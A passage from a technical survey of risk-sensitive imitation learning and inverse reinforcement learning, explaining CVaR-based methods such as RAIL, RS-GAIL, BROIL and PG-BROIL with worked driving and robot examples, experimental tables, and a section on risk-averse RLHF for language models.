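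Their remedy, risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), adds a weighted CVaR term to GAIL's objective. It uses another formula for CVaR, which suits training on samples:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\nu \left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the value-at-risk. In the earlier example with costs of 0, 2 and 10, $\nu = 2$ at $\alpha = 0.25$ gives $2 + 0.1 \times 8/0.25 = 5.2$, as before. In RAIL, the true cost is unknown, so $Z$ is the total cost of a trajectory according to the discriminator.

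Training updates the threshold $\nu$, the policy and the discriminator in turn. The threshold rises when more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled trajectories cost more than $\nu$, and falls when fewer do. The policy update makes each trajectory above the threshold less likely, in proportion to its excess cost, while trajectories below it contribute nothing to the CVaR term. The discriminator update changes the cost function to make the learner's tail worse. Lacotte and colleagues later pointed out an apparent error in the discriminator update. The published gradient reduces to a single number, though the discriminator has to adjust the costs of different states and actions separately. They corrected it in their own tests of RAIL.

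Santara and colleagues tested five tasks at $\alpha = 0.1$ (0.9 in their notation) and chose the weight on CVaR for each task by a coarse search. The table gives the mean cost of the worst tenth of trajectories, so lower is better. Most values are negative because the simulators give rewards, which count as negative costs.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
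| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL has a better tail than GAIL on every task and a better tail than the expert on three. But each figure comes from 50 trajectories, so the worst tenth is five runs, and a couple of falls can change it a lot. On Walker, GAIL already had a better tail than the expert, so heavy tails didn't appear on every task.

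RAIL's success against the experts also shows that it isn't matching anyone's attitude to risk. Santara and colleagues say they want to reduce tail risk whatever the expert's preferences. The learner would face the same penalty whether the expert was reckless or careful.

These tests are a weak check on any kind of caution. Lacotte and colleagues note that the simulated robots are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policies. A heavy tail then means that a policy sometimes performs badly because of its own noise, and a lighter tail may only mean better control. They also used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor tails.

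### Doing at least as well as the expert

Risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL), the method of Lacotte and colleagues, uses the expert's own tail as the standard. The learner should solve

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^\pi) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C^{\pi_E}),$$

where $C^\pi$ is the total cost of a trajectory under policy $\pi$. A multiplier $\lambda$ turns the constraint into a charge for any excess CVaR. Because the learner doesn't know the expert's cost function, an adversary chooses one that makes the learner look as bad as possible beside the expert. The learner then tries to reduce the difference between the two policies' scores on

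$$\text{mean} + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

Dividing this score by $1+\lambda$ gives a coherent risk measure, so it has an envelope. Two of the experiments use $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, for which the envelope allows the probability of any trajectory to shrink to two thirds of its true value or grow to 16/9 of it. Changing these probabilities also changes the visit frequencies, so each policy has a set of pessimistic frequencies, whereas GAIL considers only one. RS-GAIL compares the learner's pessimistic frequencies with the closest of the expert's.

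RAIL compares the learner's pessimistic frequencies with the expert's ordinary ones. An exact copy of the expert would have zero mismatch under RS-GAIL, but RAIL would penalise it if some of its trajectories were worse than others.

Lacotte and colleagues developed two versions. The first keeps GAIL's discriminator, which measures mismatch by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The second uses the Wasserstein distance and restricts the adversary to costs that change gradually between similar states and actions. In their implementation of both, they tried a few fixed values of $\lambda$ and didn't enforce the constraint exactly.

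They tested the methods on four tasks with added randomness. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, one push in five had a random strength. In Pendulum, one torque in five was randomly amplified. Hopper and Walker had noise in the cost. Only trajectories in the tail are informative about the tail, so each method learned from 100 expert trajectories, compared with the 1 to 20 that the original GAIL experiments needed on such tasks.

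The table shows the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.3$ for the Jensen–Shannon version, averaged over the last 100 policies of each training run. The margins are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs, and lower values are again better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
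| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL has the best average in each row, but most of its margins of error overlap with RAIL's, and no method did as well as the expert on any task. Lacotte and colleagues report that RS-GAIL's advantage became statistically significant when they kept only the ten best of the last 100 policies, chosen separately for each measure. With this selection, RS-GAIL matched the expert's CVaR on Hopper and Walker. But choosing the best policies requires the true cost function, which an imitation learner doesn't have. Even after this selection, RAIL had a slightly better combined score on Hopper, at −6,340 against −6,325, a difference within the margin of error.

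The Wasserstein version improved on a Wasserstein form of GAIL in CartPole, with a combined score of −312 against −290. Both were well behind the Jensen–Shannon version's −425 and the expert's −479. Lacotte and colleagues suspect their networks were too small for the Wasserstein version, which limits the size of their weights.

Only the CartPole and Pendulum experts learned to be cautious, since their training minimised CVaR. The Hopper and Walker experts learned on the noiseless tasks, and Lacotte and colleagues then made the cost noise largest in the regions those experts seldom visited, which made the experts look as if they had avoided danger. The Hopper and Walker results show that RS-GAIL can avoid noisy regions, but the experts on those tasks never chose between a safe option and a risky one.

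### Experts who remember

RAIL and RS-GAIL both produce memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state, and control only the mean and one level of CVaR. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, object to both restrictions. A policy that minimises the CVaR of the total cost generally has to take past costs into account, and the learner in the junction example can't copy the driver without doing so. They construct a three-step problem, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, in which every memoryless policy's distribution of total rewards is at least 0.5 from the expert's in Wasserstein distance.

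Lazzati and Metelli propose matching the expert's whole distribution of totals. If the learner's distribution is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then the means differ by at most $\epsilon$ and the CVaRs by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ at every level $\alpha$, so nobody has to choose one. The learner also needs to remember only the running total. They prove that some policy based on the state, the step and the running total has exactly the same distribution of totals as the expert, however the expert's actions depend on the past. At the second junction, for example, the learner would merge late if its total is 0 and early if its total is 10.

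The first algorithm, RS-BC, counts how often the expert took each action in each state at each (rounded) running total, and copies those proportions. The second, RS-KT, requires the transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's distribution of totals from the demonstrations and solves a linear program for the policy whose distribution is closest to it. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs grows with $H^2/\epsilon^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and doesn't depend on the number of states.

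One experiment used simulated experts with memory in 50 random environments, each with two states, two actions and five steps. After 10,000 demonstrations, the average error in matching the expert's distribution was 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for ordinary behavioural cloning. Ordinary cloning's error was already down to 0.072 after 300 demonstrations, so more data hardly helped it. When the experts had no memory, ordinary cloning did slightly better than RS-BC, with an error of 0.003 against 0.004.

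However, both algorithms need the expert's reward function as input. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a moderate number of demonstrations contains enough information when the reward is unknown but the transition probabilities are known, but they have no practical algorithm for using it.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers an unknown reward. In its model, the reward for an action varies at random, and the learner estimates the reward's probability distribution for each state and action. The method is closer to inverse reinforcement learning than GAIL is, but it still takes the attitude to risk as an input.

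Ordinary methods look for a reward under which the expert's average return is at least as good as the learner's. This one compares the distributions of returns. A return dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to fall below that threshold. With $F_E$ and $F_\pi$ as the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns are at most $z$, the violation of dominance is

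$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \max\big(F_E(z) - F_\pi(z),\, 0\big)\,dz.$$

Suppose the expert always earns 2, while the learner earns 0 or 4 with equal chances. Their averages are equal, so a method that matches averages detects no difference. But between 2 and 4, $F_E$ is 1 and $F_\pi$ is one half, and this gap of one half over an interval of length 2 gives a violation of 1. The algorithm adjusts the reward distributions to reduce the violation, while keeping them near a prior distribution supplied by the engineer.

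The policy should instead increase the violation, but the learner can't observe which quantiles to weight. So the method has the policy maximise a distortion risk measure, which is a weighted average of the return's quantiles. This family includes the spectral measures but also allows more weight on good quantiles, to represent risk-seeking. The engineer chooses the measure before training, and the default is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. Optimising one such measure doesn't guarantee dominance, which would require an advantage under all of them.

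In a small grid world, one goal gave a reliable reward and another gave a random one, and a cautious simulated agent chose the reliable goal in nine of its ten demonstrations. The method identified both goals as valuable and the second goal's reward as variable. A Bayesian method that matched only averages missed the variability and assigned high rewards to an empty corner. The result depends on assuming that the agent is cautious, because a risk-neutral agent would also avoid the second goal if its average reward were lower.

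ValueDICE imitated the cautious experts poorly in the robot experiments, which used tasks with rare penalties, such as a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each moment a running robot exceeded a speed limit. The table gives average returns, so higher is better here.

| Task | Expert | Distributional method | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE (risk-neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 | 1,259 |
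| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 |
| Walker2d | 1,478 | 1,526 | 1,321 | 798 |

The method's average return came close to the expert's on all three, but average return doesn't measure the worst outcomes. The evidence on those comes from HalfCheetah, where the learned distribution of returns was closer to the expert's than the Bayesian method's was, including in the tails.

Further HalfCheetah runs varied the risk measure. A moderate error in this choice did little harm, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ still returned 3,384. At $\alpha = 0.9$, which is nearly risk-neutral, the return fell to 2,851 and varied widely between runs. Under strongly risk-seeking measures it fell to 445. The engineer therefore needs a rough idea of the expert's risk attitude for the method to copy the expert's behavior.

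### Living demonstrators and new tasks

The methods differ in what they take for granted about the expert and in who decides how much the tail matters.

| Method | Assumption about the expert's attitude | Who sets $\alpha$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None, since only averages count | No $\alpha$ | Policy |
| RAIL | None, since the learner is cautious regardless | Engineer (0.1) | Policy |
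| RS-GAIL | The mean and one CVaR capture what matters | Engineer (0.3), with $\lambda$ | Policy |
| Return matching | Any attitude that shows in the totals | No $\alpha$ | Policy, if the reward is known |
| Distributional IRL | Close to a measure chosen in advance | Engineer (0.05) | Policy and reward distributions |

The experts in these experiments were computer policies, except in one study of mice. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* inferred rewards from 159 recorded sequences of the mice's natural behaviour, such as grooming and sniffing, and compared them with dopamine levels in the animals' brains. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with average dopamine, higher than when the model assumed fixed rewards. This comparison tests the inferred rewards, but not whether the mice had the attitude to risk that the model assumed.

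Trained policies are easier to copy than human experts. A trained policy usually has no memory and keeps the same risk attitude in every run, whereas ten of the 15 players in the earlier money game changed their action with their winnings. A policy can also repeat a task hundreds of times, including runs that end badly. A careful driver might complete a hundred recorded trips without a crash, so her worst recorded trips would only be slow ones. A learner that crashes on average once in 200 trips would have a 61% chance of also completing a hundred trips without a crash. Inferring a risk envelope avoids this problem, because the learner infers her caution from the gaps she keeps on ordinary days. The experiments don't show how well any of these methods would reproduce a person's rare failures.

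A copied policy is also of little use for predicting what the expert would do in a new task. The follower keeps a gap of 8.75 metres. If the leader started braking half the time, she would move to 9.5 metres, but a learner whose policy doesn't depend on the probability of braking would stay at 8.75. GAIL's discriminator doesn't help, because after a perfect match its output is one half everywhere and contains no information about her costs.

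The distributional method returns a reward that an engineer could use elsewhere, though the paper doesn't claim to recover the true one. If a method fixes the risk measure in advance, any error in that choice also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an engineer assumes that the follower uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, when her true level is 0.25. At a braking probability of 0.1, the model gives braking a weight of 0.2 instead of her 0.4. To explain her following distance of 8.75 metres, it must infer $k = 4$, twice the true value. If traffic then keeps her five metres behind a leader who is certain to brake, she would accept a cost of up to 30 to escape, but the model predicts up to 55.

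## Putting the caution in the learner

A learner can be cautious whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Demonstrations never fully determine what the demonstrator wants, because many cost functions fit the same behaviour and most situations don't come up while the learner is watching. A learner that commits to its best guess may behave badly where that guess is wrong. A cautious learner can instead look for behaviour that would be acceptable under every cost function it still considers plausible.

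### Ignorance and chance

CVaR is calculated from a list of cases, with a probability for each and a number for how bad it is. When the follower chooses her gap, the cases are events on the road, such as the leader braking or not braking. When a learner is unsure of the follower's costs, the cases are candidate cost functions, and the probabilities are the learner's beliefs about them. The number for each candidate is the expected total cost of a policy if that candidate is right. Researchers call uncertainty about events aleatoric and uncertainty about the cost or reward function epistemic. More demonstrations reduce epistemic uncertainty but don't make the leader more predictable.

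Protecting against uncertainty about the reward function does not necessarily protect against variation in returns from trip to trip, or vice versa. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. Policy A returns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and policy B does the reverse. For returns, CVaR is the mean over the lowest fraction $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ each policy has a CVaR of 0 over the reward functions. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between A and B has an expected return of 5 under either reward function, which raises its CVaR to 5, but the demonstrator still gets either 0 or 10 on any one trip.

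Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue for putting the caution in the learner because the right amount depends on the application. They compare a self-driving car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that comes to an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Both face the same kind of uncertainty, but only the car can cause a catastrophe, so only the car should treat the new thing as a hazard. They don't try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, and they count it as an advantage that the learner may end up safer than the demonstrator.

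### A posterior over rewards

Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions. When there are demonstrations, this distribution comes from Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007. For each candidate reward, the learner solves the planning problem and uses the Boltzmann model to calculate the probability of the demonstrations. Multiplying this by the candidate's prior probability gives its posterior probability, up to a constant factor. A random walk through the possible feature weights then samples rewards, drawing the more probable ones more often. The main experiments use 2,000 samples.

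BROIL looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where $R$ is the uncertain reward function and $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is right. At $\lambda = 1$ the learner is neutral about its own ignorance and maximises the average. At $\lambda = 0$ it considers only the reward functions under which its policy does worst. (In RS-GAIL, by contrast, $\lambda$ multiplied the CVaR.) Brown and colleagues write $\alpha$ the other way round, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.

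CVaR over reward functions also has a risk envelope, which limits the weight on each reward function to at most $1/\alpha$ times its posterior probability. Older max-min methods let an adversary choose any reward function, however improbable, and Brown and colleagues object that this makes learners too cautious. They also warn against using CVaR alone, since a car that ignored its average performance might never merge onto a busy highway.

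### The linear program

Let $d$ be the policy's occupancy measure, as in GAIL. The expected return under a reward function $R_i$ is then $R_i \cdot d$, the sum of $d(x,u)R_i(x,u)$, which is linear in $d$. With $p_i$ as the probability of $R_i$, the learner solves

$$\max_{d,\nu,z}\;\; \lambda \sum_i p_i\,(R_i \cdot d) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\nu - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

subject to $z_i \ge \nu - R_i\cdot d$ and $z_i \ge 0$ for every candidate. Here $\nu$ marks the edge of the tail, and $z_i$ is how far the return under $R_i$ falls below it. Further constraints require all visits to be non-negative and the visits leaving each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Everything is linear, so standard software finds the best policy in polynomial time. Dividing the visits to each action by the total visits to the state gives the policy.

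The junction example showed that visit frequencies don't determine the CVaR of trip costs, but they are enough here because the learner averages over events before it applies CVaR. Each candidate therefore contributes a single expected return, and the learner needs no memory of past costs. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, and cite two hours for an earlier method that optimised CVaR over events on a grid of similar size. The two minutes don't include sampling the posterior, which requires solving the planning problem repeatedly. Brown and colleagues name this as the obstacle to using BROIL on complex control tasks.

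### A worked example with three rewards

Suppose a delivery robot has learned from demonstrations on paved paths, and its new route passes a lawn that no demonstration crossed. It considers three reward functions possible, in which the owner doesn't care about the lawn, minds a little, or minds a great deal. The robot can cross the lawn or keep to the path, which is longer but has a known value.

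| Candidate reward | Probability | Return from crossing | Return from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Minds a little | 0.3 | 6 | 4 |
| Minds a great deal | 0.2 | −4 | 4 |

Crossing has an average return of $5 + 1.8 - 0.8 = 6$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the tail contains all of the last row and 0.2 of the middle row, so the CVaR of crossing is

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times 6}{0.4} = 1.$$

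BROIL scores crossing at $6\lambda + (1-\lambda) = 1 + 5\lambda$ and the path at 4, so the robot crosses if $\lambda$ is above 0.6 and keeps to the path if it is below. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the tail contains only the last row, so the CVaR of crossing is −4 and the threshold rises to $\lambda = 0.8$. The engineer chooses both $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, and neither is inferred from the owner's behavior.

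A max-min learner would always choose the path. If the probability of the last row fell to 0.001 and that of the middle row rose to 0.499, the CVaR of crossing at $\alpha = 0.4$ would be 5.98. BROIL would then cross at every $\lambda$, while the max-min learner would still go round.

### Old machines and red squares

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without demonstrations, using a prior over costs. A factory machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the owner can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the distribution of that cost has a longer tail as the machine ages. At $\lambda = 1$ the learner never replaces parts. At $\lambda = 0$, with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$, it always replaces them in the last stage and sometimes in the middle two. Randomizing in the middle stages is a hedge, like the coin toss between A and B. Lowering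 $\lambda$ from 1 improved the tail a lot for a small loss in the average.

In the next test, the learner saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red squares. The demonstrator kept to white squares and left by the exit in the bottom right corner. The demonstration did not show how bad red squares are, or whether someone starting in the top right should take a short cut through them. BROIL at $\lambda = 1$ took the short cut.

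At $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the learner's behaviour depended on how Brown and colleagues measured performance. When they used the expected return, the learner still cut through one red square, because some plausible rewards also penalise white squares, and a long detour then adds up to a large penalty. When they subtracted the demonstrator's return, the learner avoided red entirely. The demonstrator had visited only white squares, so under a reward that makes red much worse than white, a learner that enters red does far worse than she did. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that is robust in their sense may not match people's intuitions about safety.

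They compared BROIL with maximum-entropy IRL, which is risk-neutral, and with LPAL, a max-min method that Umar Syed and colleagues published in 2008. LPAL maximises its margin over the demonstrator under the worst-case reward, even if that reward is inconsistent with the demonstrations. Both methods produced very random policies. The LPAL policy avoided red but didn't always reach the exit quickly, while the maximum-entropy policy sometimes entered red and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL had a higher average return and a better CVaR than either.

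That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised over. The linear program finds the best possible combination of mean and CVaR on that posterior, so the experiment shows how far the older methods fall short, but they could hardly have beaten BROIL. The grid was also deterministic, so the demonstrator's attitude to risk couldn't have affected her route.

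### A version for larger problems

A linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record some trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every candidate reward, which gives an estimated return for each.
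3. Find the edge of the tail by trying each of those returns as the threshold.
4. Change the policy to raise its return, giving each candidate its probability times $\lambda$, plus its probability times $(1-\lambda)/\alpha$ if it is in the tail.

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, candidates in the tail have a multiplier of 4.8 and the others 0.8, so the rewards on which the current policy does worst count six times as much as the rest. Scoring the same trajectories many times takes extra computation but no extra robot runs.

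In one test with a known prior, a simulated robot had to reach a goal with grey regions on the direct route. Entering a grey region gave a bonus of 50, 40 or 0 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, or a penalty of 40 or 500 with probability 0.05 each. The average outcome is a bonus of 5, but the worst 10% of outcomes average a penalty of 270. (The published formula has the opposite sign, but the text and the results fit this reading.) The robot drove straight through at high $\lambda$, partly avoided the regions at $\lambda = 0.45$, and took a longer way round at low values. At $\lambda = 0$ training became unstable, and the policy was worse than the one at $\lambda = 0.2$ on both the average and the CVaR. Replacing CVaR with a smoother risk measure gave similar results.

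Javed and colleagues then used human input. In TrashBot, a robot has to collect pieces of trash and stay out of a grey border. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand and stated a preference within each of three pairs of trajectories. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. Five preferences over demonstrations gave no information about an uncertain region that sometimes blocked the way in the test. The researchers computed the posterior from these preferences with Bayesian REX, an earlier method. The table gives averages per episode.

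| Method | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX (average reward) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison, because both methods use the Bayesian REX posterior and differ mainly in whether they hedge. In TrashBot, the posterior's average reward valued being in the white area about as much as picking up trash, so a robot could score well by staying there. Many reward functions in the posterior gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that also had to do well under those needed to collect trash. RAIL penalises bad trajectories under a single learned cost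 function, so it had no such protection if that function was wrong. It also had less data, because the imitation methods received only the better trajectory of each pair.

The Reacher results vary a lot. With three training runs each, PG-BROIL averaged 102 steps at the target (standard deviation 60) and Bayesian REX averaged 94.5 (standard deviation 70). PG-BROIL's clearer advantage on this task is that it reached the target while mostly avoiding the uncertain region. In a boxing video game, PG-BROIL landed about 24 more hits than it took, while the same difference for the five other methods ranged from −15 to 1.7.

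Javed and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for boxing. The TrashBot and boxing values were the best of those they tried. In principle $\lambda$ expresses how much risk the user will tolerate, but here it worked as a tuning parameter. Choosing its best value requires the true measure of success, as did picking RS-GAIL's best policies.

### Caution added to caution

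Bayesian IRL assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes. If the demonstrator is risk-averse and her actions have random outcomes, the posterior will overestimate the costs because of her caution. A cautious learner then adds its own caution to these inflated costs.

In the following-distance example, a risk-neutral learner infers $k = 8$ from the driver's gap of 8.75 metres, when her true value is 2. Suppose her choices were slightly noisy, and the learner's posterior puts probability 0.25 on $k = 4$, 0.5 on $k = 8$ and 0.25 on $k = 12$. The expected cost of any gap increases linearly with $k$, so a learner that applies CVaR at 0.25 to its own uncertainty acts as though $k$ were 12 and keeps a gap of $10 - 1/(0.1 \times 12) = 9.17$ metres.

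Another learner has correctly inferred her risk measure and has the same relative uncertainty about her costs, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. The table compares the learners on the ordinary road and when the car is stuck five metres behind a leader who is certain to brake.

| Who is choosing | $k$ in use | Gap when braking has probability 0.1 | Cost of certain braking at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver herself | 2 | 8.75 | 30 |
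| Learner that assumes risk neutrality, average $k$ | 8 | 8.75 | 105 |
| The same learner with CVaR over $k$ | 12 | 9.17 | 155 |
| Learner that knows her risk measure, average $k$ | 2 | 8.75 | 30 |
| The same learner with CVaR over $k$ | 3 | 9.17 | 42.5 |

On the ordinary road the two cautious learners keep the same gap, 42 centimetres longer than the driver's, so nobody could detect the misreading there. In the emergency they differ widely. If the only escape is onto a verge at a cost of 120, the driver would stay in lane, and so would a risk-neutral learner with $k = 8$, despite its error. The cautious learner that misread her would drive onto the verge, because its value of $k$ is six times too high, a factor of 4 from the misreading and 1.5 from its own caution. If the engineer also applies CVaR at 0.25 to the leader's braking, the gap on the ordinary road grows to 9.79 metres and includes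 three layers of caution.

More data removes only one of these layers. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) prove that when a learner applies CVaR to its uncertainty about transition probabilities, its pessimism shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations, so four times the data halves it. For a bell-shaped posterior, CVaR at 0.05 lies about 2.06 standard deviations from the centre. If the posterior for $k$ has its centre at 8 and a standard deviation of 2 after 25 demonstrations, the learner acts as though $k$ were 12.1. After 2,500 demonstrations the standard deviation is 0.2 and the learner uses 8.4. The learner's value for $k$ will never reach 2, because every candidate it considers describes a risk-neutral driver. Learner-side caution guards only against uncertainty that the posterior contains, which doesn't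 include the possibility that the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

### When to keep the two apart

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* raises a similar problem in learning from people's choices. Learners that assume expected utility can confuse what people value with how they weight uncertainty. Planners that use CVaR make the robot cautious but do not model the person's own attitude to risk.

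Making the learner cautious about the reward is useful when a robot acts for someone in situations that her demonstrations didn't cover. The engineer should first remove her attitude to risk from the inferred costs, as far as the data allow, and then set the learner's own risk tolerance by how much harm a mistake would do. Caution is of little use when the robot drives for her on roads like those in her demonstrations, because it has already learned the gap she prefers. It doesn't help with prediction either. A car predicting what the driver in the next lane will do needs her costs and her risk measure, and a pessimistic estimate of her costs only biases the forecast.

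A learner could also put both explanations in its posterior. The objective of Brown and colleagues allows this, since a candidate can include a risk attitude as well as a reward function, although they see no obvious way to adapt risk-sensitive IRL to their setting because it deals with chance in the environment and not uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the learner gives equal probability to a CVaR driver with $k = 2$ and a risk-neutral one with $k = 8$. On the ordinary road the two assign the same cost to every gap, so the learner has nothing to hedge. In the emergency, staying in lane costs 30 under the first explanation and 105 under the second. If the verge costs 80 and the tail is $\alpha = 0.5$, the learner stays in lane when $\lambda$ is above two thirds and otherwise leaves the road. It is now cautious only where the demonstrations leave doubt about the cost. This caution may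 still not serve the driver, because if the first explanation is right, she incurs a cost of 80 to avoid one of 30.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models face the same choice of where to put the caution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses with high predicted reward. A penalty with coefficient $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ of the Boltzmann model) keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

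*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) takes an existing reward model as given and replaces the average in the last step with CVaR, so it trains for the worst fraction of returns under that model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of objective for each prompt separately, as the average regularised reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of sampled responses. The uncertainty here comes from the language model's random sampling of words. If the reward model wrongly gives flattery a high score, a flattering response isn't in the worst fraction, so this kind of caution doesn't discourage it.

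Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, deal with errors of that kind by treating the reward of each response as uncertain. Their pessimistic reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This is the entropic risk measure, which is convex but not coherent, because it lacks positive homogeneity. It approaches the average reward when $\beta$ is large and the lowest possible reward when $\beta$ is near zero. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The formula therefore yields all three rules that developers already used to combine several reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

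Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. The average is 0.6. The pessimistic reward is 0.18 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.84 at $\beta = 0.1$. The variance rule gives −2.6 at $\beta = 0.1$, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues warn of this failure at small $\beta$, and suggest CVaR when the distribution of rewards has heavy tails. Their argument is theoretical and depends on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. They cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) in which the models in such a group shared the same failures, so the group's estimate was confident but wrong, like the posterior centred on $k = 8$.

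Comparisons can also be false. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary reverse up to $C$ of the answers. In each of $K$ episodes the learner runs one trajectory, and a person says whether it is better than a fixed reference trajectory. The learner wants a high CVaR over complete trajectories. It gives less weight to comparisons in directions where it knows little about the reward, since a false answer does the most damage there. For known transition probabilities, the total shortfall from the best policy grows at most like

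$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms, where $d$ is the number of reward features and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the answers respond to differences in reward. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 0.2$ multiplies the first term by 2.2 but the corruption term by 5, because CVaR magnifies errors in the tail by up to $1/\alpha$.

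Ni and Lai tested this on a simulated two-step task with $\alpha = 0.2$, 6,000 episodes and 20 reversed answers. Their method's average shortfall was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version without the weights. They had no outside method to compare theirs with. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had a smaller shortfall, but its confidence sets stopped containing the true reward as the attacks grew.

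This learner is averse to bad trajectories but optimistic about the uncertain reward. It plans for the most favourable reward it can't rule out, because it learns by trying promising policies. Brown and colleagues' learner is pessimistic about the reward, because it has to act on the demonstrations it already has.

| Method | CVaR over | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive IRL | Events, as the demonstrator judges them | Inferred from her choices |
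| BROIL and PG-BROIL | Reward functions | Engineer or user, with $\lambda$ |
| Wang and Zhou | Transition probabilities | Engineer |
| *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* | Returns under one reward model | Engineer |
| Ni and Lai | Complete trajectories | An input to the algorithm |

In Ni and Lai's model, the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to the other depends only on the difference between the two total rewards. Both trajectories are already complete, so their outcomes are fixed and the answers can't show the person's attitude to risk. The level $\alpha$ has to be set some other way. To learn it from people, a system would have to ask them to compare gambles, as the simulated teachers in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* do when they choose between robot actions with several possible outcomes.

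## Whether people judge risk coherently

A learner that assumes a demonstrator obeys the four axioms of coherence is making an assumption about how people behave. Economists have asked people to compare gambles since the 1950s, and the answers can directly test that assumption. They fit coherent measures better than expected utility in some respects, but they also include choices that no coherent measure allows.

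### Allais's choices and spectral measures

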